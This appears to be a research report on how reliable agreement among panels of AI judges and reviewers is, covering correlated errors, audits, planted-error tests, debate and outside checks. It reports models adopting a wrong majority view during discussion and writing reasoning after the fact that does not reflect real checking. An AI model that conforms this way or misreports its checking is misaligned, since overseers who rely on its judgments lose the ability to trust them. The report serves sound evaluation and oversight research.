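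The benefit of mixing model families remains small because correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. With the average-difference probe, mixing families reduced the correlated half from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims and left the other half at about 5%. Individual pairs of models varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. An operator choosing a second model would therefore learn more from measuring the errors of particular pairs than from knowing who built the models. This fits with Liu and Kohli, who both found that most of the correlation between models' errors remains when the models come from different developers.

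Activations can also help find individual mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes accepted and trained a detector to rank them by how likely they were to be false. On new claims from the same dataset, the detector had an area under the curve of 0.82. On short factual statements, checking the top tenth of its ranking would have found 78% of the false agreements.

The detector did much worse on datasets it had not seen in training, where the figure fell to between 0.64 and 0.66. The version using average-difference probes ranked claims worse than chance for about one in six combinations of models and dataset. On a test of popular misconceptions, 40% of the claims the detector ranked highest were false, compared with 36% of claims chosen at random.

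Combining both models' activations did not improve the detector. A version that used only the better model's activations did slightly better, and a ranking by the two logistic probes did better still, at 0.90. Shared errors seem to be detectable because at least one model's activations point less clearly towards true.

An operator with two probes can use this without training a detector. Gorbett and colleagues ranked agreed claims by how close the less certain probe came to rejecting them. This ranking scored 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the kind of probe. In its top tenth, 23% of claims were false, compared with 10% of all agreed claims. None of these rankings detects a shared error if both models' activations clearly mark the claim as true.

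### A second model as a check on repeated errors

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that a model repeats every time it answers a question. It found that these errors do not become rarer as models get larger, and that four common ways of detecting errors all perform poorly on them. The paper's cross-model probe estimates whether an answer is wrong from the activations of the model that gave it and those of a second model reading the same answer. Adding the second model improved detection.

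This is compatible with Gorbett and colleagues' result that a second model adds nothing, because they looked only at claims that both models had already accepted. That sample excluded any error the second model would have rejected. The cross-model probe starts from one model's answers, many of which the second model may recognise as wrong. A second model helps mainly by disagreeing, so it can add little once an operator has set the disagreements aside.

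The cross-model probe works because the two models often repeat different mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports an overlap of only 9.6% between the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3.1-70B. Kim and colleagues measured something different when they found that models on one leaderboard agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. The 9.6% also reflects the many cases where one model repeats an error and the other answers correctly, which is likely when the other model is five times as large. A closer equivalent is in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, where GPT-4.1 shared roughly a quarter to two fifths of its wrong answers with each Claude model it was compared with.

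The definition of a self-consistent error also lowers the overlap, because it requires 15 identical answers. Suppose two models each give the same wrong answer to a question 90% of the time. Their most frequent answers always match, yet each model has only a 21% chance (0.9^15) of giving that answer 15 times in a row. When one model does so, the other usually would not, and the question would not count as an overlap. The questions also had free-form answers, which allow more kinds of mistakes than the multiple-choice questions Kim and colleagues used.

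The low overlap is good evidence that a second model can expose many of the errors that one model repeats. It doesn't show that agreement between the two is reliable, because comparing their answers can't reveal the errors they share. The cross-model probe can still catch some of these if the second model's activations indicate uncertainty, but it will miss those that both models treat as true.

### Using stated confidence and some known answers

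An operator with some labelled data can set a rule for when a unanimous answer is safe to accept. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, did this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B answered ten-option questions in eight subjects and saw summaries of one another's answers between rounds. Each model also stated a probability for every option, and Wang and colleagues averaged these across the three models.

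For each subject, the method uses half of the questions, whose answers are known, to set a threshold. The right option's average probability reaches this threshold on at least 95% of those questions. On a new question, the method keeps every option whose average probability reaches the threshold. If only one option remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise, the question and the remaining options go to a person. The right answer will be among the options kept about 95% of the time, provided that the new questions resemble those used to set the threshold.

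After the last round, the panel was unanimously wrong on 586 of 4,158 questions. The method flagged 81.9% of these answers for review by keeping more than one option, but it also flagged 31.9% of the unanimous right answers. The last two columns below are calculated from these counts.

| Subject | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Unanimous answers that were wrong | Wrong among those not flagged |
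|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 88.0% | 41.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% | 9% | 3% |
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% | 32% | 22% |
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% | 5% | 5% |
| All eight | 81.9% | 31.9% | 15% | 4% |

Overall, an operator would have sent about 39% of the unanimous answers to a person and reduced the error rate among the rest from 15% to 4%. But the method barely helped in two subjects. In law, the right option sometimes had such a low probability that the method had to keep every option with a probability of at least 0.3%. As a result, it flagged nearly every answer, whether right or wrong.

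In mathematics, an option needed 26%, and the method did not flag 31 of the 35 unanimous errors. Those 31 errors were 4.6% of all the mathematics questions, within the 5% that the method allows. The guarantee covers how often the set contains the right answer across all questions, not the share of unanimous errors caught, so a panel that is already right about 95% of the time can meet the target with almost no flags.

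The flags work because models can agree on an answer while giving substantial probability to other answers. A much simpler rule uses the same information and accepts a unanimous answer only if its average probability is at least 95%. This rule flagged 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones, nearly the same result as conformal prediction. Conformal prediction adds the guarantee and a short list of options for the reviewer.

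Stated probabilities are a somewhat unstable basis for either rule. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* asked models for their confidence in the same fixed answers using equivalent prompts. Changing the prompt alone moved 4% to 9% of the answers across an 80% threshold. The shared errors that both rules miss are those that every model states with high confidence, as happens with a true blind spot.

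## Testing a panel against known answers

Methods that need no known answers miss the mistakes that every model makes firmly and consistently. To measure those mistakes, an operator has to establish the correct answers to some questions. A few hundred well-chosen questions can show whether a panel's agreement is reliable enough for a particular job.

### Auditing unanimous answers at random

People usually check only the split votes. Suppose a panel makes 10,000 decisions and is unanimous on 8,600 of them, about the share in *SLR-Eval*. Reviewers who check all 1,400 split votes learn how often the panel errs when it is divided, but they would see the same results whether the unanimous decisions contained no errors or 430 (5%). Checking 300 of the unanimous decisions as well would add about a fifth to their work. At an error rate of 5%, they would expect to find 15 mistakes.

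The operator should draw the 300 at random and have a person work out each answer without seeing the panel's. If a share *p* of all the unanimous answers is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 4.9%. An operator who finds no errors in 300 answers can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives, approximately,

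upper limit = 3 ÷ *n*

which statisticians call the rule of three. To support a claim of "below 0.1%", the error rate that five independent judges seemed to promise in the first example, the operator needs 3,000 answers without a single error.

The rule also shows that a small audit proves little. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which tests judge models by planting false claims, applies the rule to its own hand checks. Reviewers found no missed errors in 31 answers, but the error rate could still be as high as about 10%.

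When an audit finds errors, the operator can use the exact upper limit on the error rate that Clopper and Pearson derived in 1934. For *k* errors in *n* answers, the limit is the error rate at which an audit of *n* answers would find *k* or fewer errors only 5% of the time.

| Errors found | Upper limit if 300 answers are checked | Answers needed to support "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
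| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1,049 |

Published intervals often leave out 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one end, which makes the upper limit somewhat higher. For example, Chen gives an upper limit of 3% for 52 models that never all failed the same question in a set of 130, while the rule of three gives 2.3%.

The operator should choose a row before starting. If someone plans to check 299 answers, finds an error and extends the audit to 473, the panel gets two chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Larger audits are also more likely to pass a good panel. If 0.5% of a panel's unanimous answers are wrong, it meets the 1% target, but an audit of 300 would find no errors only 22% of the time. An audit of 1,049 that allows up to five errors would pass the same panel 57% of the time.

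*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) includes an audit of this kind. CyberGym is a benchmark in which AI agents reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Language models checked each task's materials for inconsistencies in two rounds, and the rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks. Reviewers who saw neither the labels nor the models' reports then rechecked 90 of those tasks, which led to two corrections. Both were in a group of 149 tasks that was deliberately oversampled, with 25 rechecked. Weighting by the size of the group gives an estimated error rate of (149 ÷ 1,400) × (2 ÷ 25) = 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels.

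According to the study, groups with no observed errors may still contain some. The other 65 audited tasks represented 1,251 tasks. Even if the 65 had been a single random sample, finding no errors among them would be consistent with an error rate of up to 4.5%, or about 56 more wrong labels.

A random audit can also miss a blind spot on a rare kind of question. If 1% of unanimous answers concern one kind of question and half of those are wrong, an audit of 300 answers would include only about three of that kind. If all the other answers were correct, the overall error rate would be 0.5%, so the panel could meet a 1% target despite being wrong half the time on that kind of question.

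### Planting errors

A tester who suspects such a weakness can check for it by inserting false claims or bugs into correct text or code and counting how many the whole panel accepts.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had Claude, GPT and Gemini models and two commercial tools review them. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields and ran one reviewing program with models from six developers. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 150 errors in computer code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the material and planted the errors. It then reviewed the material in a fresh session, as did GPT-5.4.

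| Material | Found by the best single reviewer | Missed by every reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology papers | 71% | 7% |
| Papers in eight fields | 71.6% | 16.7% |
| Code, tutorials and scripts | 43% | 43% |

In all three tests, there were some errors that every reviewer missed. Some of this overlap would happen by chance. In Song's test, Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were independent, both models would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They both missed 65, which gives an error correlation of about 0.31.

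Litvak's results suggest that the systems share a blind spot for missing information. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. In one of the seven, Litvak removed a paper's details of pre-registration (a public plan filed before a study begins) and its statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers reported only the results that suited them.

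These rates depend heavily on which errors the tester chooses. The models caught nearly all of Litvak's first set, so Litvak made the errors harder to catch. A planted-error test can therefore reveal a kind of mistake that a panel misses, or compare two panels on the same mistakes. It cannot show how often a panel misses errors in ordinary work, because that also depends on how common each kind of error is, which Litvak says nobody knows for psychology papers.

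Some planted errors are not actually errors. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of theirs by hand and found that only 33 were valid. If the same share of the full set was invalid and no model flagged those changes, that alone could explain the 16.7% that every model missed. But the models probably flagged some of the invalid changes, so part of the 16.7% is likely to be actual errors that they all missed.

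Scoring causes further mistakes. Song's program matched comments to planted errors by line number and keywords, so a comment on the right line could count even if it described a different problem. Many of Claude's comments were in English while the error descriptions were in Korean, which may have lowered Claude's score. A comment may also correctly identify an error the tester did not plant. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, people examined 25 apparent false alarms and found that 22 described real errors.

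A planted-error test also needs unaltered material, because a panel that rejects everything would catch every planted error. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave twelve models 114 pairs of hardware designs written in code, each with one correct and one faulty version. GPT-4.1 accepted only 2 of the faulty designs, but it also rejected 59% of the correct ones. Adding such a model to a panel makes unanimous acceptance safer mainly by making it rare. Models can also reject a faulty design for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty designs but identified the actual fault in only 41%.

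### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Mahmud's study compares planted and natural faults most directly. For 42 of the designs, it tested the models on both a planted fault, such as a swapped operator, and a fault that a language model had made when trying to write the design. The twelve models missed 9 of 504 planted faults (1.8%) and 28 of 504 natural ones (5.6%). They rejected the correct designs, which were the same in both tests, about equally often, so they were not simply more lenient when tested on natural faults. Mahmud suggests that a planted fault stands out because it changes one visible detail, whereas a natural fault is part of code that a model wrote to look right.

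Two other studies also found lower accuracy on real cases than on artificial ones. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI papers. Human raters looked at 50 of these and found that 34% did not fit coherently with the sentences around them. Every review system in the study did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, had judge models from four developers grade mathematics solutions by school students and by language models imitating students. All four graded the students' work less accurately than the imitations. Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points on 28.7% of the students' solutions and 12.8% of the imitations.

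Planted errors therefore probably make a panel look more reliable than it is. But these studies measured how often individual models went wrong, and the average error rate does not determine how often all the models on a panel go wrong together.

Testers can make planted errors more natural. *FLAWS* (2025) has a language model identify a paper's main claims and insert an error that undermines one of them, changing several passages where needed to keep the text coherent. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates each planted bug for realism from 1 (obvious sabotage) to 5 (looks like an honest mistake). An operator could report the panel's miss rate separately for each rating. If the miss rate rises with realism, the average over all planted errors is too optimistic.

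Another option is to test the panel on errors that people found later. *PROBE* (2026) lists 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 open-source projects on 1 January 2025 and that the maintainers later fixed. These bugs occurred naturally, but the list leaves out any that nobody has fixed yet, including those in blind spots that people and models share.

Natural errors need checking as well. At first, most of Mahmud's models appeared to miss 30–50% of the faults from one code generator, but all of these apparent misses came from three designs whose logic was correct. The designs had failed their tests because of how the simulator handled time delays. In another such case, all twelve models correctly accepted a design that the test had labelled faulty, so the label made their agreement look like a shared error, as a wrong answer key would.

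### Giving every model the same corrupted input

Planted errors show which mistakes a panel shares but not why it shares them. An experiment can test one possible cause by varying only whether the models share it. *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026) did this with corrupted input.

Eight model routes received tasks in arithmetic, constraint solving, information extraction and software tool use. A route is a model served by a particular provider, so the eight were not necessarily unrelated models. Each task had a pool of corrupted versions. In one condition, all the routes received the same version. In the other, each received a version drawn separately from the pool, so some could still match by chance. To succeed, a route had to report the corruption, locate it and supply the correct replacement in a set format, along with a final answer.

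| 1,677 tasks | Separate corruption | Shared corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 59.2% | 59.9% |
| At least four of eight failed | 69.7% | 69.0% |
| All eight failed | 4.6% (77 tasks) | 7.0% (117 tasks) |

Average accuracy hardly changed, but failures by all eight routes became about 50% more common. To see how this can happen, suppose a task has two corrupted versions, one that every model repairs and one that none does. Each model fails half the time, whether the models draw their versions separately or share one. With separate draws, all eight fail together only when they all get the hard version, which happens once in 256 tasks, but with a shared version they all fail on half the tasks. An operator who monitored only average accuracy would see no difference.

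The real effect was much smaller. If the eight routes had failed independently at their average rate, all of them would have failed on at most about 25 tasks. When each route received a separately corrupted version of the task, all eight failed on 77, presumably because some tasks were harder than others. Giving them the same corrupted version added 40 more. In this experiment, having the same task contributed at least as much to joint failure as having the same corrupted version of it.

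The study did not meet its own criteria for success. Its main analysis measured how strongly failures were concentrated on the same tasks. For repairs, this concentration was 1.13 times as high with shared corruption (95% interval 1.06 to 1.20). But the analysis weighted every task equally, while the plan called for fixed, equal weights for each group of tasks. Zinner also left out a planned check, due before data collection, of whether there would be enough data, and the study would have failed it. Zinner compared the rates in the table only after the main analysis and did not adjust their intervals for the number of comparisons. The interval for the increase in failures by all eight is 0.95 to 3.82 percentage points.

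The result is also of little use for studying unanimous wrong answers. A route could give the right final answer and still fail because it did not supply the repair in the required form, and eight failed repairs need not match. For wrong final answers, the concentration ratio was 1.06, with an interval of 0.99 to 1.14, which includes 1, or no change. The experiment is therefore moderate evidence that a shared defect in the input can make a panel fail together, but weak evidence that it makes the panel agree on a wrong answer.

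### A test of whether agreement lowers trust

None of these methods directly tests the boldest claim about unanimous agreement, that it should lower trust in an answer. Kohli and Liu each found that unanimous votes were right at least as often as votes with one dissent, which counts against this claim. But both used public datasets that the models may have seen in training, and Liu's panel had only four members. A decisive test would need a larger panel and new questions.

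The questions should be a random sample of the work the panel will do, written or collected after the models' training ended. Nobody should remove a question because a model got it right or wrong, since that kind of filtering made unanimous answers look very unreliable on Humanity's Last Exam. At least two experts should settle each answer independently, without seeing any model's answer, and a third should decide where they differ. If the experts cannot agree, the question should be counted separately.

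The answer keys need careful checking because the differences of interest may be only a few percentage points, and a small share of wrong keys could hide or create them. Mao and colleagues checked their expert grading by having a second person grade 50 of the students' solutions without seeing the first set of marks. The two marks matched exactly on 82% of the solutions and never differed by two points or more, so an unclear marking scheme does not explain the judge models' much larger errors.

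The main result would be the majority's accuracy at each level of agreement: 9–0, 8–1, and the more divided votes. *CausalVerify* (2026) reports a small version of this comparison. One person classified the research methods of 30 papers without seeing the models' votes. The person's label matched the four-model panel's on 18 papers, including all four on which the models were unanimous and all five on which three agreed. But with only four unanimous papers, a panel that is generally wrong on half of its unanimous answers could still match the person on all four by chance.

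A useful test needs far more questions. Suppose a panel is right on 95% of 9–0 votes and 98% of 8–1 votes, and splits as often as Kohli's nine judges did. A test would need about 2,300 questions to detect that difference four times out of five.

The researchers should state in advance how they will interpret each possible result. They could say that unanimity lowers trust on this task if 9–0 votes are right less often than 8–1 votes and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. If 9–0 votes are right more often and the interval excludes zero, unanimity raises trust. If the interval includes zero, the test is inconclusive. The researchers should also compare the accuracy of the 9–0 votes with that of the best single model over all questions.

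*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) shows why a threshold set in advance helps. Eight models acted as judges in court cases where a lawyer's argument contained a planted error. The threshold for a substantial failure, set beforehand, was adopting the error in 20% of rulings. The models adopted it in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%), so the paper reported that the error rarely reached the ruling. Without the threshold, the paper could easily have presented 111 bad rulings as alarming.

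The same data would show whether a ninth model's answer adds information when the other eight agree. Researchers can compare how often the eight are right when the ninth agrees with them and when it disagrees. Repeating this comparison for each model on the panel would show which models' agreement is informative.

Researchers can do part of this now with public records of models' answers. Stanford AIMS Lab provides complete results for 71 models on 13,868 MMLU questions, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. That is enough to form many nine-model panels and compare their 9–0 votes with their 8–1 votes. But the strongest of these models is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, which scored 87.6%. The questions are also public, and some of the recorded answers are wrong. For at least one question, about the signatures a candidate needs to get on a ballot, none of the 71 models gave the recorded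 answer.

Mahmud has released every response from the twelve hardware reviewers, which include newer models, and Litvak has released the reviews of the psychology papers. Each set contains only one or two hundred test cases, so it can reveal particular shared errors but cannot measure small differences between 9–0 and 8–1 votes.

Anyone who reuses such records also needs a rule for missing answers. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, the panel unanimously disagreed with the answer key on 134 questions, but on 17 of them only two of the three models had given a usable answer. Counting those 17 as full agreement treats two votes as three, while dropping them removes questions that may be unusually hard.

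## Changing a panel so that its agreement tells more

If a test shows that a panel's unanimous answers are wrong too often, the operator can change the panel. A change helps if it makes the models less likely to agree on a wrong answer and leaves them about as likely to agree on a right one.

### Adding judges

Adding more models of the same general kind does little to make a panel's agreement more informative. Kohli's nine judges were worth 2.18 effective votes, and the best-chosen five were worth 2.17. Mixing model families usually helps a little, but a panel of the most accurate judge from each of the seven families was worth only 1.93 effective votes, compared with 2.09 for an average group of seven. Kohli attributes this to the best judges making their mistakes on the same hard questions.

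Combining the votes differently doesn't help much either. Kohli gave accurate judges' votes more weight and also tried Dawid and Skene's method, but neither recovered more than 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through correlated errors. Lowering the correlation would help far more. If the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.20, the same nine judges would be worth 3.5 independent votes, but Kohli leaves open how to achieve that.

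Adding people to a panel seems an obvious way to bring in different mistakes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice the figure for the nine models, but the comparison favors the people. For each pair of sentences, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the 100 that annotators had given, and graded them against the majority of the same 100. This method counts a misreading as correct if most annotators share it, whereas a misreading shared by all nine models counts as nine errors.

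The models can be given the same advantage by using Kohli's published vote counts to score them against their own majority. The nine models would then be worth about 5.3 effective votes on the main collection, close to the annotators' 5.8. This overstates the models' independence, because each model casts one of the nine votes that set its answer key, while each annotator casts only one of a hundred. A fair figure probably lies between 2.2 and 5.3, so the comparison is only weak evidence that people's errors are much more independent than models'.

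It also compares people only with one another, but an operator who adds a person to a panel of models needs to know how often that person repeats the models' mistakes. Only about a third of annotators agreed with the panel on the pairs that every model got wrong, so one added person would often have dissented from those wrong answers, and presumably from many right ones too.

### Letting the models discuss

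Many developers use a procedure they call debate, in which models read one another's answers and revise their own before the final vote. Debate usually makes full agreement more common. Wang and colleagues' three models initially disagreed on 1,963 of 4,158 questions. They all agreed on a wrong answer for 14.2% of those questions after one round of discussion and 23.9% after three.

| First answers | Questions | Unanimously wrong after three rounds |
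|---|---|---|
| All the same | 2,195 | 117 (5.3%) |
| Different | 1,963 | 469 (23.9%) |

Four-fifths of the panel's unanimous errors therefore came from questions on which the models had first disagreed. An operator who sent split votes to a person would have caught these 469 errors only by using the models' first answers, because their last answers were unanimous.

Discussion improved the answers. At least 69% of the disputed questions ended in a unanimous right answer, and the majority answer became more accurate in all eight subjects. The gain ranged from 12.4 percentage points in engineering (67.6% to 80.0%) to less than one point in psychology. Discussion can help an operator who must accept an answer to every question, but it harms one who relies on disagreement to decide what to check. An operator can get both benefits by keeping the votes from before the discussion and using them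 to choose which final answers a person should review.

Letting models discuss a question can remove most of their disagreement while barely changing their accuracy. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven providers judge whether programs were correct, before and after seeing the others' verdicts and excerpts from their reasoning. On 291 programs, one round of discussion raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. At least one judge dissented from about two-thirds of the panel's wrong decisions before discussion, but from none after three rounds. These programs were easier than average, because Shu dropped any program that received an unreadable verdict, and judges gave those mostly on contested programs.

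Good arguments explain little of this convergence. When judges changed their verdicts, they moved towards the majority they had just seen 96.3% of the time. Shu then repeated the experiment with less information.

| What each judge saw before its second verdict | Rise in unanimity, compared with full discussion |
|---|---|
| Other judges' real verdicts, without reasoning | 91.5% |
| Nothing from other judges | 79.6% |
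| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 69% |

Asking each judge to reconsider on its own removed most of the disagreement, so an operator who wants to use disagreement as a warning should record the votes before any judge reconsiders.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested panels made up of three copies of the same model, using three small open models in turn. The share of questions that a panel got unanimously wrong was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher when the copies read one another's answers than when they reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Compared with a majority vote on the first answers, discussion raised accuracy by about one percentage point for two of the models and had no clear effect for the third. In discussions of up to twelve rounds, the three copies came to be worth roughly one independent vote.

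Many of the copies seem to have settled on a new answer before reasoning about it. Batra and colleagues interrupted Qwen3.5-9B just after it had read the other copies' messages and made it answer immediately. In the cases where it later changed its answer, the forced answer already matched the new one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when it had reconsidered alone. The reasoning that such a model writes after a discussion is therefore poor evidence that it checked the answer.

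Discussion does the most harm when most of the models start out wrong. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu tested groups of small open models on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. Groups that began mostly right reached a right consensus 71% to 100% of the time, and groups that began mostly wrong did so 0% to 32% of the time. Increasing the group size from 6 to 24 models made no difference, and groups of different models scored below their best member. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports an extreme case on hard mathematics problems. At least one copy of Ministral-3-8B found the right answer independently on 53.0% of the problems, but the group's answer after debate was right on only 20.7%. A vote without discussion would also have lost some of those answers, because one right copy cannot outvote several wrong ones.

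An operator might hope to keep the revisions that fix mistakes and block those that spoil right answers. Hu explains that this is difficult because the filter has to identify which original answers were right. In one harmful revision, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts because heat moves from the hand to the ice, then adopted the reverse after seeing three others choose it. Across six model families, the best signals of a model's own correctness had an area under the curve of only 0.64 to 0.89.

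Hu concludes that adding information before the models revise helps more than filtering their revisions afterwards. The experiments partly support this. Models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when they saw a unanimous wrong group as when they saw a divided one. Hu argues for giving the group documents or tools but did not test it.

The form of the discussion also affects whether models agree. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), one round of ordinary debate raised the share of questions without a majority answer from 0.4% to 15.2% on one dataset. When each model had to state a ground for every claim, the share fell from 0.6% to 0.4%. This rule kept debate from breaking up majorities, but the majority answer can still be wrong.

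### Fresh readers and different tasks

Another approach is to give some of the models a different job. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) used AI agents to look for faults in widely used software. Some agents argued that a suspected fault was real, others tried to refute it, and some reviewers saw only the claim, not the earlier reasoning.

In one case, three agents read the specification for part of wolfSSL, an encryption library, and misread the byte order in the same way. A reviewer that started without their conclusions caught the mistake. In another, reviewers unanimously dismissed a fault in lcms2, a colour-management library, because they thought an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes to exploit it. Agarwal then had an agent search the dimension settings for a combination that would trigger the fault with less data. It found one that needed 4.8 kilobytes, and the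 fault now has an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities.

Agarwal treats unanimity as a warning because of these two cases, which are far too few to support a general rule. The agents that misread the byte order came from one model family, and the reviewer that corrected them was both fresh and a stronger model, so its greater ability may explain the correction. Agarwal also doesn't count the unanimous verdicts that turned out to be right, and Kohli and Liu's counts are evidence against treating unanimity as a warning.

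The lcms2 case is still a useful guide to what an operator can vary. The reviewers who dismissed the fault had all considered whether a plausible attack existed, and more votes on that question would probably have given the same result. Searching for the smallest harmful file was a different task, and its result did not depend on anyone's opinion of what was plausible.

Reviewers from another developer also helped. In a file-system library, they found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that agents from the original family had approved. But Agarwal changed the procedure during the project and never removed one part at a time to see its effect. Agents instructed to refute claims may also reject real faults. Agarwal's agents rejected about 79% of some 171 suspected faults, and nobody measured how many of those were real.

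### Checks that do not ask a model

In Agarwal's most striking failure, ten agents reviewed a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, another encryption library. The flaw would let an attacker learn about a secret message by sending altered versions and watching how the software responded. All ten agents confirmed it. Another agent then compiled the software and ran three test cases. The responses that would have differed if the flaw were real were identical, so an attacker would have learned nothing from them. The reviewers had all assumed that correct formatting meant the software had recovered the real key, which is true only of the original message.

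A test like this is valuable because the software behaves the same way whatever misconception the reviewers share. Suppose 50 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong. Another model and an outside test each accept 95% of the right answers, but the model also accepts 90% of the wrong ones because it shares the panel's blind spot, while the test accepts only 20%. The share of wrong answers then falls from 5% to 4.7% among those the extra model accepts, and to 1.1% among those that pass the test.

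The operator should let a failed test block a unanimous answer, instead of counting it as one vote. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the outcome of running a fifth of the available tests for each program. Before discussion, this corrected the panel's decision in only 8 of 2,037 substitutions, because one vote can change the decision of seven judges only when they are split 4–3. After discussion, it corrected none.

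Outside checks also have weaknesses. Running a program tests it only on the inputs that someone tries. A test can measure the wrong thing. One of Agarwal's tests for leaked secrets in wolfSSL detected the test program's own calculation and reported it as a leak. A source document can contain the same mistake as the models, as the uncorrected European Union laws did. Even so, a test is less likely than another model to share a model's error, unless the model being checked wrote the test.

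Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, ranks checks by where their standard of correctness comes from.

| Level | Source of the standard | What passing the check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A language model's own statement | Nothing guaranteed |
| 1 | Fixed rules taken from the task | The answer fits the rules |
| 2 | An independent known answer, measurement or test result | The answers checked are correct |
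| 3 | A property that a program can decide | Nothing is missing, for that property |
| 4 | A proof system for a whole field | Nothing is missing, within that field |

Yin's distinction between the middle levels is easy to overlook. Substituting 3 into *x*² = 9 confirms that 3 is a solution but doesn't show that −3 is one too. Similarly, running a program can confirm a bug that a panel reported without showing that the panel found every bug.

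Yin places a second model's answer at level 0 because its errors resemble those of the model it checks. This is right about guarantees but undervalues the answer as evidence. Kohli's judges also made correlated errors, yet they were much more reliable when they all agreed.

### What a formal proof leaves open

A formal proof is the strictest of these checks. A program verifies every step, so no panel needs to vote on whether the reasoning holds. But someone must first translate the question into a formal statement, and the program cannot check whether that statement means what the person intended. Suppose a clinical trial accepts patients aged 18 or over, and a model writes the rule as "age greater than 18". Software can be proved to follow this rule and still turn away every 18-year-old.

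Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, measured how often two translations of the same text agree, using 96 descriptions of who may join a clinical trial. One model turned the numerical criteria into a formal condition in Dafny, a language for writing programs and proving facts about them. A second model wrote a program from the same text without seeing the first model's limits, and Dafny checked whether the program met the condition.

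When GPT-4.1-mini did both jobs in separate sessions, the program met the condition for 54 of the 91 usable texts (59.3%). For another 26.4%, the two versions set incompatible limits, and for the remaining 14.3%, one version included criteria that the other left out. A newer pair, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, met it for only 34.4%. Part of the disagreement comes from the instructions, because Maji told one model to keep to the literal wording and the other to infer limits the text only implied.

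In an earlier version of the experiment, both models worked from the same list of facts extracted from the text. The check succeeded for 50 of 52 documents because the models had no chance to interpret the text differently. Any mistake in the list would have passed into both the condition and the program. The same can happen in any panel whose members receive a summary instead of the original material.

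A proof can also hide a lack of independence. In one of Maji's cases, the program passed by calling the condition it was supposed to meet, so its passing gave no evidence of how the second model had interpreted the text.

These results leave the proofs intact, but they show that people should spend their time checking the formal statements. A formal statement is often far shorter than its proof, and a person who understands the original question can read the statement and test it on a few cases, such as an 18-year-old patient. If the statement is too long to read, comparing two separate translations of the question can reveal differences for a person to settle, though both translations may share a misreading.

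### Deciding whether to accept a unanimous answer

An outside check is worth its cost if the harm it prevents is greater. An operator should run it on a unanimous answer when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *K*

Here *q* is the error rate among unanimous answers, *d* is the share of those errors that the check would catch, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *K* is the cost of the check, including the expected cost of rejecting right answers. A cautious operator sets *q* to the upper limit from a random audit. The table compares an automatic test that costs one cent and catches 80% of errors with a human review that costs $5 and catches 90%.

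| Upper limit on the error rate | Run the test if an error would cost more than | Pay for the review if an error would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $12.50 | $5,556 |
| 1% | $1.25 | $556 |
| 5% | $0.25 | $111 |

If the error rate for unanimous decisions is at most 1%, the operator could accept a unanimous decision on a $40 refund without human review, but should pay for a review of a $2,000 one. The automatic test would be worthwhile for both. The same rule works for split votes if the operator uses the audited error rate for split votes, which will usually be higher.

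The audited rate should come from the same kind of question and the same stage of the process as the answers being judged, because agreement after discussion can be much less reliable than agreement between first answers. It doesn't apply when someone can choose questions to exploit a shared mistake, as an attacker does by registering a package name that several models invent. Without an audit, the best single model's error rate on similar work is a reasonable starting figure. Kohli's unanimous answers had a lower error rate than that, but a panel with a serious blind spot could do worse.

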